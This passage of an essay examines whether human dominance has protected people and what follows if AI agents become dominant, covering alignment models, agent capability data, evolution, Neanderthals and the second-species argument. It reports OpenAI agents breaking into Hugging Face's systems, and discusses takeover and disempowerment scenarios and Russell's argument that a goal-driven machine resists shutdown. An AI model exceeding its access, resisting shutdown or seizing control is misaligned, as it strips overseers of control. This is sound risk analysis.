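# Human dominance as a safeguard against harm, and what could replace it when AI agents become dominant

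## What human dominance means, and how AI agents bear on it

Human dominance means that humans are the one species able to prevail over every other. People decide which forests stand, which rivers are dammed for power and which animals are farmed, and no other animal can overrule them. More generally, dominance is the ability of one group to prevail in conflicts over resources and to set the terms on which others live. A group can have the first ability without the second. Wolves can drive a bear off a carcass, for example, but they don't control how the bear lives afterwards. A farmer has both abilities, because he wins the land and also decides what the cattle eat, when they breed and when they die.

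Some arguments about AI risk assume that human dominance has kept people safe, and that people would lose that safety if AI systems became the stronger party. This assumption combines three claims: that dominance did protect people, that capable AI would end it, and that nothing else would protect them in its place. Any one of these could be false while the others are true. Evaluating them requires being clear about what dominance is, since people easily confuse it with intelligence, numbers, or control over particular machines.

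Intelligence helps a group become dominant, and AI researchers rely on that link when they compare people with gorillas in what they call the gorilla problem. But a clever person alone on a savannah at night is still vulnerable to predators. Human dominance depends on what many people do together, with tools, stored knowledge and supply lines that no individual could rebuild. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject for a similar reason the idea that advanced intelligence leads straight to human extinction. They argue that when an AI system acts on its own, its capability matters in combination with its autonomy, its access to the outside world, its persistence and the weakness of the safeguards around it.

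Population size is an even poorer guide to dominance. Chickens outnumber people several times over but don't control how anyone lives, so the number of running AI agents cannot show who is dominant.

People can lose control of a machine without humanity losing its dominance, as when a car's brakes fail. OpenAI lost control of its agents when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but it could still pause some of its training afterwards, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. People might also lose their dominance while keeping a working off switch for every machine, if hospitals, payments and power grids all depended on those machines and switching them off would do too much harm. Sienicki and Sienicki count human dependence among the reasons why an off switch may not be enough.

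Dominance also belongs to humans as a group, and individuals share in it very unequally. A president, a prisoner and a two-year-old all belong to the dominant species, but the two-year-old can't overpower anyone. The species' dominance settles conflicts between people and wolves, but not conflicts among people. Most people therefore already live among others who could overpower them, and rely on something besides their own strength for safety.

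### Agents, alignment and disempowerment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting with little human direction. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts agents, which can work for minutes or hours, with chatbots, whose exchanges are often short and self-contained. If asked why a program runs slowly, a chatbot offers advice, while an agent can open the files, time the program, rewrite the slow part, run the tests and start over if they fail.

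We can speak of an agent's goals without making any claim about its inner life. In the game-theoretic paper *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) infers AI systems' preferences from what they reliably do. The argument assumes only that the systems act as if they pursue goals, and that those goals can differ from the ones their developers intended.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals give weight to what is good for humans. Mohseni expresses it as a number α between 0 and 1:

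AI's payoff = (1 − α) × G + α × H

Here G is how much the AI achieves of its own goal and H is how well off humans are. At α = 0 the AI gives people resources only to pay for what they provide. At α = 1 it pursues only human welfare. The value of α depends on the units of G and H, so a statement like "this system is 90% aligned" means little by itself.

The definition does not specify which humans it refers to. An agent that does everything its owner wants is perfectly aligned with its owner but may be dangerous to everyone else.

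Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the decisions that shape society, whether or not people die. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, because people might survive and even prosper with no realistic way of regaining influence over their civilisation's direction. People can delegate decisions without being disempowered. If a town lets software time its traffic lights, the council can still replace the software or go back to the old timetable. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system they have adopted, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They also insist that evidence for one step, such as a growing transfer of authority to AI, is not evidence for the later steps.

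Losing dominance is therefore different from becoming disempowered. A weaker group can still have real influence over decisions, as small minorities do in some democracies. A group can also gradually give up its influence to systems without being defeated in a conflict.

### Who the stronger party would be

If AI agents came to hold the stronger position, the effect on people would depend on whose goals the agents served. There are three broad possibilities.

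One AI system might prevail over everyone. It could run as thousands of copies in many places and still count as one party, provided the copies pursued the same goals. People would then have no comparable AI system to turn to for help. Most of Mohseni's results treat the AI side as a single party.

Alternatively, many AI agents with differing goals might share the dominant position. Rivalry among them could help people if some agents had reason to restrain others, or harm people if the agents competed for land and energy that people also use. Mohseni examines a case in which AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than those that keep fewer. Alignment then lasts only as long as somebody reliably penalises the misaligned variants.

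The agents might instead do exactly what a few people tell them to do. Humans would still nominally be the dominant species, but most people would lose whatever share of that dominance they had. Mohseni points out that the stronger party would then be the people who control the AI. Aligning the AI better with those people would not help everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki note that harm from human misuse may begin with a system working just as its makers intended.

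These futures call for different safeguards, and present-day facts do not clearly favour any one future. Thousands of copies of one model might act as a single party or, if given different instructions, as thousands of separate parties. Competition among many agents might also end with a single winner.

### Four things that can keep a weaker party safe

Weakness does not always lead to harm. Ordinary life offers four reasons why a stronger party might leave a weaker one alone or treat it well.

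- **The weaker party can hurt the stronger.** A gardener steers the mower around a wasps' nest. He could destroy the nest, but the stings would cost more than the strip of lawn is worth.
- **The stronger party needs the weaker.** A restaurant owner puts up with a bad-tempered cook because nobody else can run the kitchen on a Saturday night.
- **Rules bind the stronger party.** A landlord who would like a tenant gone by Friday waits out the notice period, since a court would make him pay for changing the locks.
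- **The stronger party cares about the weaker.** A parent gets up at three in the morning for a baby who can offer nothing in return and has no idea what a court is.

The wasps and the cook have leverage, meaning they can inflict or withhold something and are treated better because of it. The tenant's safety depends on a third party strong enough to make the landlord comply, which raises the question of who could do that when the landlord is an AI system. The baby depends entirely on the parent's goodwill.

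Each of these reasons has advocates in the debate about AI, several of whom Mohseni cites. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. Robin Hanson, also an economist, trusts in a law that all parties accept. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton holds that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, expects AI systems to stay subservient because humans set their goals. His view is closer to care than to a fifth reason, in the thin sense that the systems' goals would have to give weight to what people want.

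In practice the four overlap. An office worker can resign at an awkward moment, damage the firm's reputation or go to a tribunal, and may also be on good terms with the boss. Everyday experience is therefore a weak guide to how well any one of the four would prevent harm on its own, as it might have to if AI agents weaken the others.

### AI agents in late 2026

Researchers usually measure AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model has a 50% chance of success, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

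METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure follows METR's usual standard, those models still fail at about half of such tasks.

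AI models do worse on tasks where the quality of the work can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside the companies are more modest than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. By these estimates, an agent's chance of success falls below 50% on real tasks that would take a person a few hours, far short of a week. Success rates also varied with the type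 of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter standard of 80% success and estimates task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments. Benchmark-based estimates at the same standard are 33 to 41 times longer. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. Both kinds of measurement show improvement, but neither measures an ability to win conflicts over resources, so the length of software tasks that AI can complete is limited evidence of dominance.

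Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, from Anthropic's own disclosures, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The Russian technology site ixbt.com (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more. Agents at OpenAI did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day.

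Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic found no area of this work where Claude ran without people. But supervision at this scale is largely automatic. Software checks each action before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human.

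METR's outside assessment of the same company followed on 5 November. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. According to The Indian Express' summary of the findings, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

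Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quotes the passage in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

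For now, agents depend heavily on people. People manufacture and install the chips that agents run on, wire, cool and repair the buildings that house those chips, and maintain the grids that power them. Agents cannot legally hold property or sign contracts, so a person or a company has to do it for them. Even in research, where agents are strongest, OpenAI's staff credit humans with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models. Mohseni names two developments that could end this dependence: AI able to do all the work humans do, and robots able to run the whole supply chain for computing. He allows that even these may not end it if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

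Humans have also begun to depend on AI agents. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the people on their team.

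## What dominance has protected people from, and what it has not

The claim that human dominance has kept people safe means that people would have suffered more harm if an equally or more capable species had lived alongside them. Nobody can test this by experiment, so the evidence is indirect and comes from what kills people today, how humans evolved, and the long period when *Homo sapiens* was one of several human species.

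A world where people lacked the spears, fences and rifles that let them beat lions would clearly have been more dangerous than ours. But nobody expects AI agents to leave people weaker than lions, so arguments about AI need a different comparison, with a world where people keep their rifles but share the planet with another creature that also has rifles. The two comparisons are easy to confuse.

The answer also depends on what the other species would have been like. One that hunted the same deer as people would have done more damage than one that lived on the sea floor, and a friendly one might have passed on a cure for smallpox. The claim can't hold for every imaginable rival, but it could still hold for the kind most likely to arise, a species that lives much as people do and wants much the same things.

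### What kills people now

Large predators kill few people today, probably a few thousand a year at most, and dominance explains much of that. People have shot or driven out big cats, bears and wolves from most of the places where people live, and they usually soon kill a tiger that starts eating villagers. Snakes kill far more people, roughly 100,000 a year, and mosquitoes kill even more by spreading malaria. A farmer can kill almost any snake he sees, but that doesn't protect him from one he steps on in the dark. Boots, a torch and a nearby supply of antivenom would help him more than greater dominance over snakes.

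Dominance protects people even less from infection. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) ranks COVID-19 as the world's leading cause of death in 2021, after adjusting for the age of populations, and as the twentieth by 2023. The disease killed about 18 million people between 2019 and 2023, even though no other animal could challenge human dominance. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year. Dominance may even add to the danger, because keeping billions of chickens and pigs at close quarters gives viruses more chances to cross into humans.

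Death rates from tuberculosis, measles and diarrhoeal diseases have nevertheless fallen steeply since 1990. The Lancet's *New Global Burden of Disease Study* reports that the worldwide age-adjusted death rate has fallen 67% since 1950. Humans were already dominant in 1950, so becoming dominant can't have caused that fall. Vaccines, clean water, antibiotics and better food are more plausible causes.

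A defender of the claim could reply that dominance made those things possible, because vaccine research needs farms that produce a surplus and scientists who are safe enough to do their work. That is a fair point, but people can have security and surplus without being unrivalled. France and Germany developed vaccines in the nineteenth century while each had an equally capable and often hostile neighbour.

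Natural disasters kill tens of thousands of people in a typical year and over 200,000 in a very bad one, such as 2004, when the Indian Ocean tsunami struck. Dominance over other species does not prevent earthquakes. Solid buildings, storm warnings and evacuation plans save lives, and people would need them just as much if they had a rival for dominance.

Human dominance has not stopped people from harming one another. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide homicide rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. In a population of about 8.2 billion, the 2024 rate amounts to a little over 400,000 deaths. Homicides reached a record of around 458,000 in 2021, more than the deaths from armed conflict and terrorism combined, according to Arab News' *Killings hit record high in 2021 as post-lockdown stress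 grew* (2023).

The homicide rate in Latin America and the Caribbean is 19.3 per 100,000 people, about twenty times the rate of 0.9 in eastern and south-eastern Asia. People in both regions belong to the same dominant species, so the difference must come from something else, such as policing, the reach of organised crime or the reliability of the courts. Affection doesn't guarantee safety either, since partners or relatives committed almost 60% of the killings of women in 2024.

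War and other organised violence also killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 187,000. States took part in 65 conflicts in 2025, the most in any year since UCDP's records began in 1946, and the war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people. Massacres and other one-sided attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of killings in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

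Counts of war deaths vary widely with the method. The report that gives the homicide rate also includes figures from the UN's human rights office, which documented 37,163 civilian deaths in 2025, 23% fewer than in 2024. Uppsala University, however, found a steep rise in attacks on civilians. Homicide and conflict figures also overlap, because the UN counts terrorist killings as homicides (Our World in Data, 2026). With those caveats, people killed roughly 650,000 other people in a recent year, or about one in every hundred deaths. That is far fewer than heart disease kills and far more than tigers, lions and bears kill.

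These figures show how much harm remains after people have beaten every animal competitor. Nobody was killed by a rival intelligent species last year, but no such species existed, so the lack of deaths doesn't indicate whether one would have been dangerous.

### How other people became the main competitors

When wolves and famine kill fewer people, more people survive to compete for the same land. The biologist Richard Alexander built a theory of human intelligence on this idea. In essays published in 1989 and 1990, he proposed that early humans coped so well with predators, weather and food shortages that they became "their own principal hostile force of nature". Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, developed the hypothesis and tested it against fossils and brain structure.

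"Ecological dominance" has a special meaning here. A species is ecologically dominant to the extent that interactions among its own members, rather than outside causes, determine which individuals survive and reproduce. A lion prevails over nearly every animal it meets, but hunger and disease may still strongly affect which lions leave cubs. Kudzu, a fast-growing vine, is very successful but not ecologically dominant at all.

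The proposed mechanism is a cycle. Tools, thrown weapons and perhaps fire reduced losses to predators and hunger, so populations grew. More people then competed for the same resources and mates, and individuals did best if they belonged to a strong coalition. Intelligence helped people hold a coalition together and predict what their rivals would do. More intelligent people also hunted better and made better tools, which further reduced outside threats and restarted the cycle. In most species, something eventually stops this kind of escalation. A male guppy with a larger, brighter tail attracts more females, but also more predators. Early humans had less and less to fear from outside, so little limited the growth of their intelligence.

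The fossils fit this account fairly well. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, had smaller jaws and teeth than earlier human relatives, ate more meat and had a larger brain. Brains kept growing until about 50,000 years ago, with no sudden jumps when new ways of hunting appeared. They were not noticeably larger where the climate was harshest, as we would expect if cold or drought had been the main pressure. Chimpanzees throw things at one another but never while hunting, and humans seem to have special mental abilities for dodging thrown objects as well as aiming them, which suggests that our ancestors threw things at one another and not only at prey.

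Flinn and colleagues admit that the archaeological evidence isn't conclusive. Brains first grew at the same time as diets improved, which theories based on hunting and foraging also predict. The hypothesis is also about who leaves descendants, not only who kills whom, so losing a mate to a more charming neighbour counts as much as losing a fight. We therefore can't conclude that other people became the leading cause of death.

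Even so, the hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that defeating an outside enemy reduces total harm by as much as the enemy inflicted, because some of the danger returns as competition among the survivors. The same reasoning complicates the comparison with a rival species, which would have threatened people but might also have given human groups a reason to stop fighting one another. No one knows how those two effects would have balanced.

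### Sharing the world with Neanderthals

*Homo sapiens* once had a near-equal. Neanderthals emerged in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago and probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, according to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. If *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, it shared the world with Neanderthals for about four-fifths of its history, though the two lived largely apart for most of that time. Modern humans had spread across Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and where the two populations met, they sometimes had children together.

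Neanderthals seem to have done *Homo sapiens* no lasting damage, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous a capable rival is, because *Homo sapiens* was the species that survived. The Neanderthals died out after a species at least as capable as themselves arrived in their territory. If *Homo sapiens* caused their extinction, it is the closest thing to direct evidence that people are safer without a rival.

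Researchers haven't settled whether they did. The explanations fall into four groups, and several of them could be true together.

A small population can die out through bad luck in births and deaths, even without an enemy. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 150,000 in the studies that *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* draws on. In that paper's simulations, a large, dense population would have survived unless something made it collapse suddenly, but the archaeological record doesn't suggest that such a population existed. Late Neanderthals were also genetically very similar. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most of them to a single expansion that began in south-western France about 65,000 years ago.

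**Climate.** *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* models where the climate suited Neanderthals and finds that this area shrank with each successive cold period. But it had been about as small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and Neanderthals survived both times. One difference the last time was the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* instead finds that suitable territory held steady or grew while the population fell, and suggests that the remaining groups had become cut off from one another and from better land. On either account, a shortage of suitable climate doesn't fully explain why Neanderthals disappeared.

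**Competition.** The same paper regards claims of direct confrontation between the two species as unproven, but argues that the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best habitats. It relies on the biologist Georgy Gause's principle that two species can't coexist indefinitely if they live in exactly the same way in a uniform environment. The principle doesn't apply to species that live differently. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, as Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out, and some now live in animals' guts.

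If small groups of modern humans kept arriving and having children with Neanderthals, the Neanderthal share of ancestry could have shrunk until they no longer existed as a separate population.

These explanations differ in how much harm they involve. Neanderthals whose grandchildren were mostly *Homo sapiens* need not have suffered, but those who starved because other hunters had reached the valley first suffered a great deal, even if nobody attacked them. The evidence moderately supports the idea that a capable competitor endangers a small, scattered population and can do so without hostility. It's a weaker guide to what would happen to eight billion people with cities and armies.

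### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Humans' long survival puts a firm limit on one kind of danger. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the survival record to estimate the greatest yearly risk of extinction that people could have faced from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. Some people might also conclude that dominance must have kept humans alive, simply because humans are dominant and have survived for so long.

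They start by supposing that the yearly risk, μ, has stayed the same. The chance of lasting t years is then

chance of survival = e^(−μt)

Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been about 1 in 14,000, the species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk had been 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. Surviving those odds would be lucky but not astonishing, so this tighter limit warrants only modest confidence. Counting from two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared, lowers the tighter limit to 1 in 870,000. These are all upper limits, and the actual risk could be far lower.

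These ceilings on yearly extinction risk could be too low, because only species that have survived can calculate their own risk. If intelligent beings need a long time to develop science, every species that does the calculation will have a long record of survival, however dangerous its world has been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with several models of how long science takes to develop. When the timing depends on a single chance step, the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. In that case, if the yearly risk had been very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, before anything killed them, and would have a short record.

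The objection succeeds only if science almost never arrives early, for example if it always takes about 195,000 years. The paper argues that this is implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The ceilings also agree with other evidence, such as the rate at which asteroids at least five kilometres across strike the Earth, which is about once every six million years.

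So natural extinction is very unlikely in any given year, but this doesn't show that dominance is the reason. *Homo sapiens* survived most of its 200,000 years while Neanderthals were still alive, before it was the only human species. Many of the hazards in the calculation, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would be equally dangerous to a species with or without rivals.

Other animals have also survived for long periods without being dominant. The highest of the cited fossil-based estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. That is well below the upper bounds on the risk for *Homo sapiens*, so surviving for 200,000 years is not unusual for a mammal. *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years but still went extinct.

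One source lists features that make extinction less likely for any mammal, among them a large range, a large population and a varied diet. Humans have all of these. *Extinction of the human species* similarly notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments. Dominance probably helped people to spread so widely, and this may be the strongest case that it has protected the species. But once people live on every continent, the spread itself protects them from a local disaster.

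The survival models also don't address a selection effect. If Neanderthals had outlasted *Homo sapiens*, they would now be the dominant species with the long record. The winner of such a contest will find that dominance and survival go together in its own past, but it would also need to look at the losers to learn whether one caused the other.

### Dangers of human making

The survival record covers only risks that have stayed the same or declined. It can't set a limit on the danger from nuclear weapons, because people have had them for less than a century. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and his co-authors on the paper judge that human-made risks of extinction are probably greater than natural ones.

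The paper's main illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone by blocking out sunlight and ruining harvests, then at the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk. But Kennedy's figure was one man's impression during an exceptionally dangerous year, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption. According to the paper itself, estimates of human-made risk rely far more on speculation than estimates of natural risk do.

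The comparison would still hold with quite large errors, though. The risk in the example is over 250 times the lowest ceiling, 1 in 870,000. Human activity can also make natural dangers worse, for example when aeroplanes spread a disease that would once have died out in a single valley, or when a government mistakes an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates.

Dominance over other species doesn't protect people from dangers they create themselves, such as nuclear war and climate change. Nuclear war is a conflict between people, so power over other species doesn't help a government stop it. Much of the danger comes from the same abilities that made people dominant. The tools and large-scale cooperation that let them defeat other animals also let them build missiles and burn enough coal to change the climate.

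The record therefore supports only the limited claim that dominance removed outside rivals but left people exposed to one another and to their own technology. If AI agents ended human dominance, people could again face an outside rival, in addition to all the dangers they already face.

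## The argument that more capable AI would take humanity's place

Whether AI agents would end human dominance depends partly on where that dominance comes from. A common argument attributes it to intelligence and concludes that a more intelligent newcomer would take over humanity's position. In its simplest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their cognitive abilities.
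2. AI systems will come to exceed humans in those abilities.
3. A group that exceeds the dominant group in those abilities will become dominant in its place.
4. The group that used to be dominant then depends on the newcomer's choices.

If all four are true, AI systems will end up setting the terms on which people live, as farmers do for cattle. Those terms might still be good. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, gives a stronger version of the argument, in which the future also loses most of its value. That conclusion needs a further premise about what the AI systems would want.

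### Turing, the gorillas and the second species

The idea is older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned machines for fear that they would replace humans as the supreme beings on Earth. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had Butler in mind when he took up the question in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a radio discussion programme. He predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. He noted that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In another broadcast that year, he considered turning off the machines' power at strategic moments, but thought that people would feel humbled as a species even if this worked.

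The best-known image is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) points out that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell thinks they can, if they build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Gorillas never had that option, because they didn't design humans and couldn't test a few of them first.

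A year later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more careful version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), warning that humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Ngo defends four claims: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, it will pursue large-scale goals autonomously, those goals will conflict with human ones, and it will gain control of humanity's future as a result. He sees a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

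Ngo's version of the argument addresses where an AI system's goals would come from, whereas the gorilla comparison takes goals for granted. Early humans already wanted food and territory, but an AI system has to get its goals from training. Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI and least confident that it will pursue large-scale goals of its own. He concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too much on comparisons with people, and adds that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence.

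### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to knowledge that groups build up over many generations. He uses cases like that of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of malnutrition in 1861 beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. Burke and Wills ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha, nardoo, but skipped preparation steps that make it safe. Henrich also cites tests in which small children did about as well as chimpanzees at judging space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others.

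If Henrich is right, a brilliant machine working alone would be no more dominant than a brilliant explorer lost in the desert. But culture and individual intelligence are hard to separate. *Limits to Learning* argues that language, technology and complex societies drove the growth of human brains, and that larger brains probably learn more from the same experience. *The Selfish Machine* cites Henrich but still attributes human dominance to intelligence, mostly collective intelligence.

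AI systems can also accumulate culture, perhaps much faster than humans do. A surgeon who masters a new operation needs years to train the next surgeon. When an AI model learns a skill, its developer can make as many copies of the model as the available computers allow, as AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) points out. Models can also exchange updates to their weights, the numbers that encode what they have learned. *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles* quotes Ngo, who therefore expects superintelligence to arrive as a collective of copies. The commentary adds, however, that when an AI system copies itself, it creates a group whose behaviour it can't fully predict and which might threaten its original goal.

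AI systems also start with much of human culture, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. They learn less of what people know but never wrote down, such as how a particular technician gets an old turbine running again.

Henrich's account therefore raises the standard that AI would have to meet, but doesn't refute the argument. AI agents would have to outperform not only individual people but also laboratories, companies and armies, which have their own stored knowledge and AI tools.

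It is still uncertain whether AI agents will become more capable than humans. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, saw no fundamental obstacle to general-purpose AI but thought it needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including in making decisions over long periods. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, though they have improved more on benchmarks than in real company work. Russell also expects no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, because its abilities are so uneven that it might surpass every human at hacking and still be poor at plumbing.

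He also warns against relying on AI research to fail. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, though not how often that happens.

### When greater ability brings dominance

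Among animals in general, intelligence seems to have little to do with dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't control how moths live. AI Impacts lists this as an objection to the argument, along with the example of the pocket calculator, which is better than people at arithmetic but has no power over them.

A defender can reply that only some cognitive abilities matter. Ngo is concerned about AI that becomes better than people at the tasks that keep people in control, such as coordinating large societies and developing technology. Elephants can't do either, so being cleverer than moths gains them little. This reply answers the objection but narrows the claim, because skill at mathematics or chess would then be evidence of a coming change in dominance only if it carried over to tasks like logistics, persuasion and engineering.

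Definitions can also make the link between intelligence and dominance look stronger than it is. Russell describes a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Under these definitions, it is almost a tautology that the more intelligent side will prevail. It is then uncertain whether AI will be more intelligent in this broad sense. A system that plans brilliantly but can't persuade people to supply what it needs, such as electricity, isn't very intelligent by this standard.

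Something can also prevail without being intelligent. AI Frontiers compares uncontrolled AGI to invasive species such as cane toads and zebra mussels, which acquire resources, protect themselves and multiply. Cane toads poisoned the Australian predators that tried to eat them; they didn't outwit them. In *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, Butterick expects the AI that dominates people to be "brutally stupid", something like an advertising network that has learned to control what people believe. If he is right, tests of reasoning ability could fail to detect the danger.

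### Capable servants

Yann LeCun thinks that people will remain the "apex species" even after AI becomes more intelligent than they are. In a social media post, he wrote that the main fallacy in the debate about AI and human extinction is equating intelligence with dominance. He points out that the cleverest people don't usually run things, and that many of them don't want to. He thinks the desire to dominate evolved in species that live in social hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, and that orangutans lack it because they are solitary, though clever. LeCun expects developers to build AI that resembles a politician's brilliant aide who doesn't want the politician's job.

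The comparison with staff is less reassuring than it sounds, because an aide's obedience depends on more than a modest character. She also needs her salary and would face colleagues, police and courts if she tried to seize power. Even with these constraints, staff sometimes take over. In the Frankish kingdom, officials called mayors of the palace controlled the agenda and governed for decades in the name of increasingly powerless kings. In 751 one of them, Pepin, deposed the king and took the crown himself.

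Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI to dogs instead. Natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive animals, but breeders have selected against aggression towards people, and most dogs are friendly. Developers and customers likewise prefer AI that is helpful and harmless. The article also describes the opposite view of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition among companies and militaries amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish AI.

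The article's test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. AI passes for now because people decide which models to develop and release. But people could gradually give up that control if AI keeps doing more of the work of building its successors, as it has at Anthropic. Domestication is also imperfect. Human Progress acknowledges that dogs still bite and cattle still resist slaughter, so it calls for developers to build AI without even a hint of self-preservation.

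Russell explains why that could be difficult. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. This would be true even if its designers never gave it a survival instinct and it had no interest in power. Money and computing power are also useful for almost any goal, so machines with very different goals might all try to acquire them.

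This reasoning applies most clearly to a machine that pursues one fixed goal at any cost. A machine that also gives weight to instructions to stop has a reason to let people switch it off. LeCun expects developers to build this second kind of machine, whereas Russell doubts that the usual methods will produce it. Much of their disagreement is about engineering, so the fact that orangutans don't form hierarchies can't settle it.

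### Small forces that defeated large ones

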